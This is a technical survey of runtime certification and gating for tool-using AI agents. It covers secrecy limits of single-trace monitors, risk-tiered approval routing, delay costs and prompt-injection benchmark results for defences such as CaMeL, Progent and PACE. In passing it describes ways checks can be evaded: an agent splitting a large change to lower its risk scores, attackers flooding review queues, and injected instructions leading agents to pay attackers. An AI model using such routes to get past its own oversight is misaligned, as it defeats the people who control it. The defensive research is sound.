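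### Secrets that no single trace reveals

Waiting doesn't work for secrecy, because whether a program has leaked a secret can depend on what it would have done if the secret had been different. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) developed a theory of such requirements in *Hyperproperties*, modeling a system as the set T of all traces it can produce. A trace property P is a set of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies it if all its traces are in P (T ⊆ P). A hyperproperty H is a collection of acceptable sets of traces, and the system satisfies it if T itself is in H (T ∈ H).

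Access control is a trace property, since each operation either respects the user's rights or doesn't. An average response time of under one second across all runs is a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the others. Noninterference, which requires that secret inputs not affect what outsiders see, is also a hyperproperty.

Liu Yanglet and colleagues treat privacy as a property of the trace, because an agent can expose personal data in prompts, logs or tool calls even when its final answer contains none. This is a good argument against checking only the output, and many of their examples concern single traces. A certifier can tell from one trace, with its history, whether an agent exceeded its query budget, read a file without permission or kept a record for too long. But their examples also include limits on the purpose for which an agent uses data, and checking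 these can require comparing traces.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free or busy, but not why. Suppose the user is free on Monday and Tuesday and busy on Wednesday. The assistant offers Monday if Wednesday's appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Tuesday if it is a confidential job interview. Both offers are true and neither mentions the interview, but someone who knows the pattern can work out from an offer of Tuesday that the user has one.

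The requirement, slightly simplified, is that for any two of the assistant's traces *t* and *t′*,

if request(t) = request(t′) and free-busy(t) = free-busy(t′), then offer(t) = offer(t′)

Any trace satisfies this property when compared with itself, so each trace complies on its own. A monitor that sees only one trace at a time therefore raises a false alarm whenever it flags one. If it never raises false alarms, it never detects a violation either, however intelligent it is. None of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares different runs. When nine language models saw the steps of such a leak one by one, they approved them almost every time, but they flagged the leak when they saw both runs together.

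This shows a limit of the first axiom. Liu Yanglet and colleagues define a policy as a set L of permitted traces. If L contains both the Monday and Tuesday traces, an assistant that produces both is permissible by definition. If L excludes one of them, the certifier blocks a harmless offer. The exact secrecy requirement can't be written as a set of permitted traces, so the theorems don't apply to it. A zero-knowledge certificate that a trace belongs to L has the same limit.

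A gate can create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The program satisfies a policy that its possible outputs must be the same whatever the secret is. If somebody removes the first two options, the program always outputs the secret. A gate works by removing traces, which can never break a trace property but can break a secrecy requirement. Suppose a company's certifier holds payments to any supplier under confidential investigation. A supplier that has always been paid on time can then guess that it is under investigation when a payment is late.

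Taint tracking, a common defence, labels sensitive data and follows them through the system. It would stop the assistant from copying the word "interview" into an email. It wouldn't help with the choice between Monday and Tuesday, because no labelled data reach the message. The certifier could block every message once the assistant has read the reasons for appointments, but this would prevent nearly all of the assistant's work.

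It is better to keep the reasons from the assistant. Hamlen and colleagues describe a similar fix for a file whose existence must stay secret. Their system changes untrusted programs so that they receive a directory listing without the file, so it never has to decide whether a program would have leaked anything. Similarly, an executor could give the assistant a calendar that shows only free and busy times. The certifier can confirm from a single trace that the assistant received this version and had no other access to the calendar. Schneider notes that monitors which claim to prevent leaks all work this way, by enforcing a stricter rule that implies secrecy. But the assistant can then no longer do work that requires the reasons, such as moving the least important meeting.

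If the assistant has to know the reasons, the company can run it several times with different reasons and compare its offers. But a language model's output can vary from run to run, so a single difference may be due to chance. Pandey and colleagues prove that no monitor can reliably tell from a single run whether a random agent is safe or leaky, and that comparing many runs provides only statistical evidence.

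### The case for a cautious certifier

Defenders of certification reply that a certifier doesn't have to recognise every permitted action. The soundness axiom requires only that C lie inside L, so a certifier that can't reach a decision may refuse or escalate. This is a good answer to the results about programs, which rule out a certifier that is both sound and complete but allow one that is only sound. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a check for whether programs end. No check can identify every program that eventually ends, but one can accept only programs that end within 100 steps. It then rejects slower programs that would also have ended.

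Pérez-Acle develops this reply into a theorem that a gatekeeper needs a checkable list containing everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. It can admit or refuse anything in between. The invoice company might require the certifier to pass any invoice that matches an order, names the account on file and stays within the limits, and to stop any payment that breaks a limit. An otherwise correct invoice that misspells the supplier's name falls in between, and the company loses little if an employee has to look at it.

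Whether caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Liu Yanglet and colleagues suggest minimising αu + βm, where α and β are the weights given to unsafe certifications (u) and missed ones (m). Suppose a stricter certifier in the first example above passed only 1 forbidden proposal instead of 5, but missed 300 permitted ones instead of 150. The risk per executed trace would fall from 0.66 to 0.17 per cent, and the yield from 75.5 to 60.1 per cent. The stricter certifier would avoid 4 unsafe certifications but miss 150 more permitted proposals, so it is the better choice if an unsafe certification is more than 37.5 times as harmful as a missed one. A fraudulent transfer is probably that much more harmful than the loss of a few minutes of an employee's time.

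Escalation can recover some of the lost yield, and Liu Yanglet and colleagues argue that escalation is sometimes the only permissible answer. But the overall risk then also depends on whoever reviews the escalated cases. Suppose the original certifier escalates the 150 permitted proposals it missed, together with 20 forbidden ones that it can't classify. A reviewer approves all 150 and, by mistake, 10 of the 20. The executor now carries out 915 proposals, of which 15 are forbidden. Recall rises to 100 per cent, but the risk per executed trace more than doubles, from 0.66 to 1.6 per cent. This reviewer approves half of the forbidden proposals, which is fairly careful compared with the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands they saw.

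Caution helps less with the gaps that the theorems don't cover. A stricter certifier can require better evidence, such as confirmation of a new account through a telephone number already on file. But it has no effect on an agent that holds its own token, and it can't correct a rule that nobody realises is wrong. Bhattarai and Vu accept this and recommend enforced boundaries as one layer of protection among several.

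## How much delay does certification add, and how can it be reduced?

A certificate can take two milliseconds or ten minutes to obtain, depending mostly on who or what issues it. Rule engines and simple cryptographic proofs usually need only milliseconds, but language models are slower. In a test reported in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.5 took 3.75 seconds per step. A guard model that explained its verdicts added 1.57 seconds, while one that answered only "safe" or "unsafe" took 0.15 seconds. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed guards for robots over whole tasks. A guard that only matched rules took almost no time, guards that made one call to a small model per check took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and those that made several calls took 7.6 to 22.8 seconds. A person may take minutes or even days.

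### Matching the check to the risk

Liu Yanglet and colleagues accept that certifying every trace in full may be infeasible. Their main answer is the six tiers of risk mentioned earlier, C0 to C5, which require more evidence as the stakes rise. An action with no outside effect needs only a log entry (C0), and a low-risk answer needs a brief record of its sources (C1). A claim made to a client needs evidence (C2). Access to sensitive data needs proof that the agent may use the data for this purpose (C3). Regulated or irreversible actions need authorisation, policy and risk checks, and an audit record (C4). The most serious actions go to a person, an outside body or a regulator (C5). They give no method for deciding which tier an action belongs to.

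The Sovereign Assurance Boundary, which issues the certificates for the broker described earlier, has such a method. In He and Yu's design, a compiler first turns the agent's request into a typed contract, a record with fixed fields for the operation, the target, the conditions that must hold before and after, and the way to reverse the change. For the earlier firewall change, the contract lists the firewall and port 443 and gives deleting the rule as the way to reverse the change. A collector then gathers evidence, such as network measurements, the current settings and the incident ticket, and computes a digest, or fingerprint, of this evidence. Every approval covers both the contract and the digest.

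Next, the system calculates a consequence score:

R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

The terms cover much the same risks as the score for He and Yu's quorum of models: the resources and services affected (B), the extra privileges needed (P), the sensitivity of the data (D), irreversibility (I) and gaps in the evidence (U). Engineers choose the five weights by replaying past incidents and comparing the results with experts' judgements, and they favour escalation when the evidence is thin.

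A sum can be low even when an action poses one serious danger. Suppose each term runs from 0 to 1 and each weight is 2. Deleting the only copy of a backup might score 1 for irreversibility and 0.1 on the other four terms, for a total of 2.8 out of 10. A moderate change that scores 0.4 on every term gets 4.0, so the deletion would get the weaker check if only the score counted. The quorum's formula avoids this by taking the largest term. Here the protection has to come from the company's policy, which helps determine the level and can set requirements for a type of action that apply even when the score is low.

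| Level | Example | What the change needs |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A diagnostic query | Nothing further, because the agent can only read |
| L1 | Restarting a batch of machines | A person submits the change the agent has drafted |
| L2 | Restarting a service that stores no data | A rule check |
| L3 | Adding capacity, or returning to an earlier version | A vote by a quorum of models |
| L4 | Changing a firewall or exporting logs | A quorum vote and signatures from human operators |
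| L5 | Deleting audit logs | The agent may never do this |

A lighter route between the rule check and the full quorum uses several automatic validators to check syntax, measurements and dependencies. In He and Yu's example, the firewall change scored 8.5, which put it at L4.

### A test with 500 contracts

He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 contracts: 200 for cloud systems, 150 for software releases and 150 for data operations. Three engineers independently labelled each contract with the correct decision, the correct route and whether the change was safe. They settled disagreements by discussion and majority vote. The prototype then processed the whole set five times on one workstation, making 2,500 attempts. Two of its three validators had to approve a change for a quorum, and the security validator could veto it.

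| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median delay with a rule check only | 1.84 ms |
| Median delay with a quorum | 185 ms |
| Unsafe admissions | 0.4% |
| Routes that matched the engineers' choice | 96.8% |
| Human approvals avoided, compared with asking a person every time | 68.2% |

The delays are probably lower than a company would see in practice, because the prototype replayed recorded or invented evidence and only simulated the changes. On real cloud services, the broker alone typically added 28 to 137 milliseconds. A vote in 185 milliseconds is also fast compared with the 1.57 seconds a single guard model needed in the *SAFETY SENTRY* test.

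The error rates are based on 500 contracts, because testing the same contracts again adds no new cases. If the 0.4 per cent is a share of all contracts, it means two contracts, and the true rate for similar contracts could plausibly be between 0.05 and 1.4 per cent. The list of contracts was fixed, so the test did not cover repeated attempts by a hijacked agent.

Because its unsafe rate is above zero, this certifier is not sound, at least by the engineers' standard, which included human intent as well as written policy. The theorems in the previous section do not apply to the whole certifier, but they could still apply to a route that uses only exact rules.

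### Where the waiting time goes

Suppose that 70 per cent of an agent's proposals need only a rule check, 25 per cent need a quorum, and 5 per cent go to a person who answers after ten minutes. These shares are assumptions. If He and Yu's medians stand in for the average delays on the first two routes, the average wait in seconds is

0.70 × 0.00184 + 0.25 × 0.185 + 0.05 × 600 ≈ 0.001 + 0.046 + 30 ≈ 30

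Human review accounts for 99.8 per cent of the average delay. Sending 4 per cent of proposals to a person instead of 5 per cent would cut the average by six seconds, while making the rules and the quorum instantaneous would cut it by a twentieth of a second. Even a quorum that took ten seconds would add only about 2.5 seconds to the average.

Most proposals wait far less than 30 seconds, and a few wait ten minutes. Long jobs are likely to include one of the few. In a job with 20 actions, the probability that at least one goes to a person is

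1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

if the actions are independent, so nearly two-thirds of such jobs would stop for at least ten minutes.

The share of proposals that need human review varies with the work. In He and Yu's test it was 31.8 per cent. If each of those waited ten minutes, the average wait across all proposals would be more than three minutes. The number of reviewers also limits throughput. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each case can handle six an hour. If 5 per cent of proposals need review, one reviewer can keep up with 120 proposals an hour, and above that rate the queue keeps growing.

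### One approval for several actions

A company can save the most time by asking people for approval less often. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a decision the user has already approved may take several tool calls to carry out, and that these calls need no new approval. For example, an employee could approve a list of twelve exact payments at once instead of answering twelve requests.

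Certifying a whole plan at once works only if the plan stays the same. According to *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), agents on long jobs often change their plans after an unexpected observation, a failure or a handover to another agent. The certifier can then recheck the whole plan, which may be best for a short one. For longer plans, it can record which rules and obligations each change affects and recheck only those. A customer service agent might, for example, have permission to rebook or refund within one customer's account, up to a certain amount and for a limited time. If the rebooking fails, the agent can switch to a refund without asking again, but its new plan can't include another account.

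*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests first approving limited exploration when an agent needs it to write a plan. The agent then looks for a plan that fits the permissions it already has, and requests any additional permissions separately.

Broader approvals are riskier. An employee can easily review twelve exact payments, but approving "pay this month's invoices" also authorizes payment of a fraudulent invoice that arrives later.

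### Reusing earlier decisions

A certifier can also store a decision and apply it when the same case comes up again. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) allows this for human approvals if the policy version is the same, the new case exactly matches the old one after software removes irrelevant differences such as line endings, and the original reviewer still has the authority to approve it. The system then writes a new record that points to the original decision, and the executor checks this record like any other.

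To estimate the savings, the researchers replayed public records of three kinds of work.

| Work | Cases | Reviews avoided | Reused decisions that differed from the recorded ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging code written by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | about 4% |
| Publishing machine translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | about 32% |
| Accepting writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | about 38% |

Reuse saved the most reviews where it was least reliable. A different decision isn't always a mistake, since two translators may edit the same sentence differently, but an identical case doesn't guarantee an identical human decision. Almost no cases recurred in code merging, which is the closest of the three to the actions in this field. The records also contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the third condition remains untested on real data.

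Rules that exempt a whole class of cases can avoid more reviews. When Bindschaedler and colleagues added one for code changes that affected only documentation, the share of reviews avoided rose from 0.9 to 8.5 per cent, and only about 1 per cent of the avoided reviews had a recorded outcome that differed from the rule's. A similar rule for short, supposedly low-risk translations produced a different outcome from the human editors' decision in roughly 63 per cent of the additional cases it covered.

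A stored decision can also go out of date. *Faramesh* treats one as valid only while the policy version and the relevant state are unchanged. *Matoi* (2026) states more generally that "a cache hit is not an authorization decision", because a finding about an action's effects can still be correct after the budget has run out or an approval has been revoked. The invoice certifier could reuse its finding that an order matches an invoice, but it must look up the supplier's total for the day every time.

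*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) compared checking before every action with reusing recent results, on a test system for sharing data between companies. Checking the agreement and its revocation status every time added 20.4 milliseconds per call, or about a second over a 50-step plan. Reusing each result for five seconds cut the added time to 0.04 milliseconds per call, but after a revocation the system permitted another 99 actions and took five seconds to refuse one. With a check every time, it permitted none and refused the first within 34 milliseconds. For an agent that needs several seconds to choose each action, saving 20 milliseconds is hardly worth that risk.

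Checking for changes too crudely also adds delay, because each needless rejection requires a new certificate. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared ways of deciding whether a database change should block a pending action. After harmless changes, two guards that checked only version numbers blocked 80 and 100 per cent of actions, while a guard that checked the safety condition itself blocked none. A certificate that includes the condition "this account is still the one on file" can therefore remain valid after a correction to the supplier's postal address.

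### Checking while the agent keeps working

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reduces delay by letting an agent start its next step while a verifier examines the previous one. If the verifier changes the result substantially, the system goes back and repeats the affected steps. This reduced execution time by up to 48.7 per cent compared with waiting for each check. A single verifier can make a step take up to 28.9 times as long, so Sherlock also concentrates its checks on the steps where errors do the most damage. These are usually the last step, then the first, then those that combine several inputs.

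A simple formula gives the expected saving. If the check takes *c* seconds, the next step takes *w*, and the check fails with probability *p*, the expected time is

(1 − p) × max(c, w) + p × (c + w)

With the times of 1.57 and 3.75 seconds from the *SAFETY SENTRY* test and a failure rate of 5 per cent, the formula gives 3.83 seconds, compared with 5.32 seconds if the agent waits for the check. The formula leaves out the time needed to discard work after a failed check.

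Work can be discarded only if nothing has left the system. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) warns that an agent which acts and reasons at the same time may send out a harmful action before slower monitoring can intervene. The guard in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) follows an agent's tool calls as they happen but, to avoid delaying each one, intervenes only before the final reply, when any payment made by a tool call would already have gone out.

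To reduce delay safely, the agent can do harmless work while the payment is still on hold. If an employee spends ten minutes phoning a supplier about a new account number, the invoice agent can use that time to match the next twenty invoices to their orders. The payment still takes ten minutes, but the other work continues. But even reading isn't always harmless, because a database query can expose private data or use up a query budget.

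### Acting first and undoing later

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting agents act first and having people check the results. It argues that people often find it easier to judge an outcome than the code that would produce it. For files, the system uses version control to restore earlier copies. For databases, it either holds the transaction open until the user confirms it, or asks a language model for a command that would reverse the change and tests that command in an isolated container. The paper acknowledges that an email can be unsent only for a short time after it is sent. For such actions, the system limits the possible damage by restricting which accounts the agent can use.

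Later designs treat reversible and irreversible actions differently. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a trip. The agent reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately, because it can cancel them if a later step fails, but it sends the confirmation email only when the whole booking is ready. In a test with 500 emails that should not have gone out because the job had failed or changed, Atomix stopped them all and still delivered 500 valid ones. A system that only reversed actions afterwards let out 400 of the invalid emails, and Atomix itself let out 300 when the email had the wrong label.

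Atomix still requires a check before an irreversible action, such as sending an email. It checks whether the job is ready to finish, not whether a policy permits the action, but a designer can add a policy check at that point.

The reasons an action can't be fully undone depend on the action. A refund is a new payment that the recipient has to agree to make, and a fraudster won't agree. More generally, *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a reversing action needs its own permissions, can fail, and may not remove every consequence of the original. After a disclosure, the company can delete the file it sent, but not the recipient's copies or what the recipient has learned. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that other agents can make matters worse by acting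 on a change before anyone reverses it.

Whether a deletion is reversible depends on having a copy. Metere calls an action reversible only if the system holds a recent snapshot and can restore it without outside help, so the same operation can be reversible by one route and irreversible by another, as at PocketOS. A company can reduce delay by making more actions reversible, so that they pass with a lighter check. However, the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory and state.

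### When the router is wrong

Risk tiers save time only if each proposal goes to the right check. An agreement rate of 96.8 per cent doesn't show whether the misrouted proposals got too light a check or too strict a one. In the example where 5 per cent of proposals need a person, a router that never sent any to a person could still be right 95 per cent of the time.

Suppose the router sends 32 of 1,000 proposals to the wrong check. If all 32 needed only a rule check but went to a person, the average wait would rise from 30 to about 49 seconds. If all 32 needed a person but got only a rule check, a person would see only 18 of the 50 proposals that required one. The average wait would fall to about 11 seconds, so a company that tracked only delays would mistake this failure for an improvement.

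He and Yu recognise that hidden dependencies can make a change look safer than it is, and that overcautious scoring can overload the reviewers. Their scoring component lies outside the trusted base, even though a wrong score could send a dangerous change to a weak check. An agent might deliberately lower its scores by splitting a large change into small ones, since each score covers a single contract.

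*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that an attacker could also use up the capacity for careful checks by submitting a flood of borderline proposals. Quotas help against this. *Subjects, Not Authors* simulated a network whose members submit drafts for human approval, with one member flooding the queue. A per-member limit raised the number of other members' drafts that reviewers handled from 3,340 to 7,116, and cut the flooder's from 3,860 to 84.

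The safest arrangement is to set a minimum check for each type of action and let the score raise it but never lower it. A person would then review every permanent deletion, however low its score. The company would wait longer for some harmless deletions, but neither a badly chosen weight nor a misleading description could get the last backup deleted after only a two-millisecond rule check.

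## How do these gates perform in tests of security and usefulness?

A test of a gate has to report both the share of attacks that still succeed and the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes, because a gate that refuses every action stops every attack but is useless. *CT0* (2026) compares several guards on the same agent. One that matched fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent then completed only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 without a guard. Another let 2 attacks through, and the agent completed 22 of 32 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 23 without a guard.

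These quantities resemble the unsafe and missed certifications defined earlier, except that benchmarks usually count whole tasks, not single proposals. The difference matters for long tasks. If a certifier wrongly refuses 2 per cent of permitted proposals, independently of each other, a task with 18 steps meets at least one wrong refusal with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁸ ≈ 0.30

so a certifier with a high yield can still spoil nearly a third of such tasks, unless the agent can recover from a refusal.

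### Two benchmarks

The usual test of security is a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AgentDojo*. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. The agent has 97 tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. Pairing these tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker, gives 629 cases in which the data the agent reads contain hostile instructions. Researchers then report three rates:

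- Benign utility is the share of the 97 tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The attack success rate is the share of the 629 cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

An ordinary program calculates these rates from the agent's answers and the final state of the simulated accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an attack that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. They found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak models often failed at the attacker's task too. A gate can therefore look secure merely because researchers tested it on a weak agent.

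The other benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), has no attackers. It tests customer-service agents that have to follow a written policy while helping a customer played by a second language model. It has 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks the customer can act too, for example by switching off airplane mode on a simulated phone. A single score measures compliance and helpfulness together. It depends mainly on the final state of the database or the phone, so an agent fails a task if it grants a forbidden refund or withholds one the customer was due. The simulated customers made mistakes in 16 per cent of the telecom conversations that Barres and colleagues checked and 40 per cent of the retail ones.

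### CaMeL and Progent

Two systems from 2025 gave the first strong results for rule-based gates. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti developed with another group, one language model writes a plan using only the user's request. A second model reads untrusted data but cannot call tools. A program then carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, and that agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it.

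*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent's design unchanged and checks each tool call against a list of rules, blocking any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules for each task and updates them as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether an update would allow any new calls. Updates that would do so need approval, and 6 per cent of them did. Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent without reducing utility, even though every request for wider permissions was approved in the test. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules and those requests.

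In later tests, CaMeL reduced utility far more than the survey suggests. In *SecureClaw* (2026), no attack on CaMeL succeeded in 629 cases, but when it was not under attack it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while Progent completed 59. *Kairos* (2026) and *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a newer gate, also reran CaMeL and Progent.

| Test on AgentDojo | System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
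|---|---|---|---|
| *Kairos*, one of three agents | CaMeL | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| | Progent | 5.4% | 82.1% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen-3.8-27B | No gate | 48.0% | 62.6% |
| | CaMeL | 0.3% | 35.1% |
| | Progent | 3.0% | 57.8% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | No gate | 100% | 73.8% |
| | CaMeL | 36.1% | 57.0% |
| | Progent | 69.0% | 62.9% |

The figures from Li and colleagues are for the most successful of three types of attack. Even so, the results for GPT-5.6 Luna are hard to reconcile with the others, since CaMeL's checks do not depend on the agent resisting an attack. *Kairos* ran CaMeL with its security policies enforced, and different settings may explain part of the gap. The data may also contain errors. On another benchmark, Li and colleagues give CaMeL five figures in a row that match a different defence's figures on a third benchmark, which looks like a copying mistake. Their comparisons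 with rival systems therefore deserve some caution.

The gap in usefulness between agents with and without a gate widens on harder tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) offers more changeable tasks than AgentDojo, and the best defence it compared on GPT-4o completed 53.4 per cent of them, down from about 80 per cent on AgentDojo. In Li and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, agents without a gate completed 63 to 75 per cent of tasks. With CaMeL, two models completed none and a third completed 3.75 per cent, while agents with Progent completed between 10 and 27 per cent. A likely reason for CaMeL's low scores is that it plans before it reads any data, which works poorly when later steps depend on earlier results.

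### PACE and the version that was not tested

PACE, short for Provenance-Aware Capability Enforcement, checks each tool call immediately before it runs. The call passes through four phases:

1. Propose: the software freezes the call's arguments, looks up where each came from, and lists the effects the call would have, such as which resource it would change and whether the change would last.
2. Certify: one check looks for a path from secret or untrusted data to an unsafe effect, and finds the cheapest way to cut it. Another tests the effects against nine requirements, including authorisation, confidentiality and budget. Separate verifiers recheck both results.
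3. Enforce: the executor allows, limits, rewrites or blocks the call before the tool runs.
4. Finalize: the software records what happened and updates the history it will use for the next call.

The permissions in the second phase come only from the user's authenticated request, so nothing the agent reads can widen them.

Li and colleagues describe two versions of PACE. In the certified version, PACE-C, the executor must keep every cut, and any call it changes must pass the effect check again. The proofs about whole jobs apply to this version. PACE-P is more lenient. It can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check accepts it, and it can run a repaired call without certifying it again. It also allows some low-impact calls that fail the authorisation or budget check. All the experiments used PACE-P, so they did not test PACE-C, which has the stronger guarantee.

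Across eight benchmarks and three models, PACE-P had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. On AgentDojo, the rate fell from 48 per cent to zero with Qwen, from 99.8 to 5.1 per cent with DeepSeek, and from 100 to 8.1 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna. Utility fell by less than three percentage points in each case.

Another experiment tested Qwen on 198 AgentDojo cases and 60 AgentDyn cases, with parts of the system switched on and off. It gives the best indication of how PACE-C might perform.

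| Parts switched on | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Effect check only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Everything (PACE-P) | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

The path check alone blocks nearly all useful work. PACE-P completes more tasks largely because it overrides those blocks, which the certified version, PACE-C, is not allowed to do. PACE-C would therefore probably complete far fewer tasks than the published results suggest. Most of the security comes from the effect check, which is also the part most like a certifier comparing a proposal with written permissions. Utility halved on AgentDyn but fell by less than three points on the full benchmark. Li and colleagues point out that the smaller set contains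 a different mix of tasks.

The researchers also tested PACE-P with a program that kept revising its attacks in response to the gate's decisions. The program succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against an unprotected agent and in none against PACE-P. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE-P could still be as high as 11.4 per cent. The researchers drew these cases from the 375 of AgentDojo's 629 in which the attacker's goal lay outside the user's authorisation, and they left out the banking tasks. The results therefore do not cover the other 254 cases, where the harmful action is of a kind the request permits, as when an invoice agent pays a fraudulent invoice.

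### Replaying recorded attacks

It is also possible to test rules without running an agent. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, whose classification of rules appeared earlier, applied a monitoring program called MonPoly to recorded runs from AgentDojo and to 483 attacks from STAC, a collection in which a series of harmless-looking calls ends in a harmful one. The rules use temporal logic, which adds expressions for time to ordinary logic. One of them is

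□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

where □ means "at every moment" and ◆ means "at some earlier moment". In words, an approval must come before every destructive action. Four similar rules cover payments, sending data outside, removing protections, and changing devices or settings.

The five rules flagged 71.8 per cent of the STAC attacks and 70.1 per cent of the 1,931 attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o in AgentDojo. They also flagged 29.3 per cent of the 123 runs without an attack. These false alarms occur because the user in AgentDojo speaks only once, at the start, so no run contains an approval of a proposed action. A rule that requires approval before a payment therefore flags every payment.

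A rule can do better if it uses information that the records do contain. For payments, the researchers tried

□ ∀p (transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p))

which allows a transfer only to a payee who has already appeared in the account data. Compared with the general payment rule, false alarms on banking tasks fell from 11 to 6 in 25 runs, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. However, when the researchers tampered with the history the rule relied on, 94 per cent of its alarms disappeared. Accepting a payee only from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made brought this figure down to zero, with no loss of detection and no extra false alarms. On clean records the two versions of the rule give identical results, so only a test with an attacker can tell them apart.

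Replay exposes every rule to exactly the same recorded behaviour, so chance variation in a model's answers cannot favour one rule, and other people can repeat the test. Three other monitors flagged the same 347 STAC attacks as MonPoly. The recordings also show how early an alarm would have come. In AgentDojo, it would have come before the final harmful call in 52.4 per cent of successful attacks and at that call in another 17.7 per cent.

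But a recording doesn't show how an agent would respond to being blocked. It might ask the user for approval, find another route or give up. The 70.1 per cent is therefore a detection rate, not the share of attacks prevented. The 29.3 per cent doesn't measure lost tasks either, since some users would have approved the action at once. Recordings that include the user's permission would help. In the original τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, 52.5 per cent of 1,980 runs include it before a change to the database. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure how well a gate detects them.

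### JevAct's mixed results

*Think Before You Act* (2026) tests a gate called JevAct on ordinary customer service. Before the agents start work, Claude Opus 4.6 turns the written policy into program code, yes-or-no questions, and a rule for combining the answers. When an agent proposes a change, the code checks whatever can be verified from the records, such as dates and amounts. A decision model called Kev then answers the questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for a cancellation. Kev outputs only a probability for each possible answer. In the telecom tasks, JevAct also checks whether an agent that is about to give up has tried every troubleshooting step.

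If a check fails, the agent receives an explanation and can revise its proposal. But after two failed proposals for a change, the next one runs without a check. JevAct also counts a question as passed unless Kev assigns "yes" a probability of 5 per cent or less, and it treats a crash in the checking code as a pass. A certifier would refuse or escalate in each case, so JevAct is closer to a reviewer limited to two rejections per change.

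The study covered eleven models but did not run every model on every test. BFCL, the third benchmark, consists of 800 function-calling exercises without a written policy. The first number in each cell is the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts without JevAct, and the second is the share with it.

| Model | Airline | Telecom | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.0 → 46.0% | 11.4 → 17.5% | 38.2 → 47.8% |
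| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0 → 76.0% | 39.5 → 80.7% | 55.9 → 59.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48.0 → 44.0% | 28.1 → 34.2% | 33.6 → 33.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42.0 → 50.0% | 28.9 → 51.8% | 39.9 → 47.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.0 → 76.0% | 57.9 → 81.6% | 48.1 → 49.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.0 → 66.0% | 53.5 → 68.4% | 41.4 → 45.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 19.3 → 31.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 74.6 → 82.5% | – |
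| Llama 3.3 70B | – | – | 10.5 → 11.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | – | – | 15.5 → 17.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | – | – | 61.5 → 61.6% |

Every agent improved on the telecom tasks, but the gain may depend on which model plays the simulated customer. When a different model played the customer, the score fell by 1.8 percentage points.

The airline tasks are the closest to certification, because JevAct checks only proposed changes in them, such as bookings and refunds. Four agents improved and two got worse. With 50 tasks, each one changes the score by two points, so most of these differences are small. JevAct rarely intervened with the stronger agents, sending back an average of 0.08 proposals per task for Opus 4.6 and 0.03 for Qwen.

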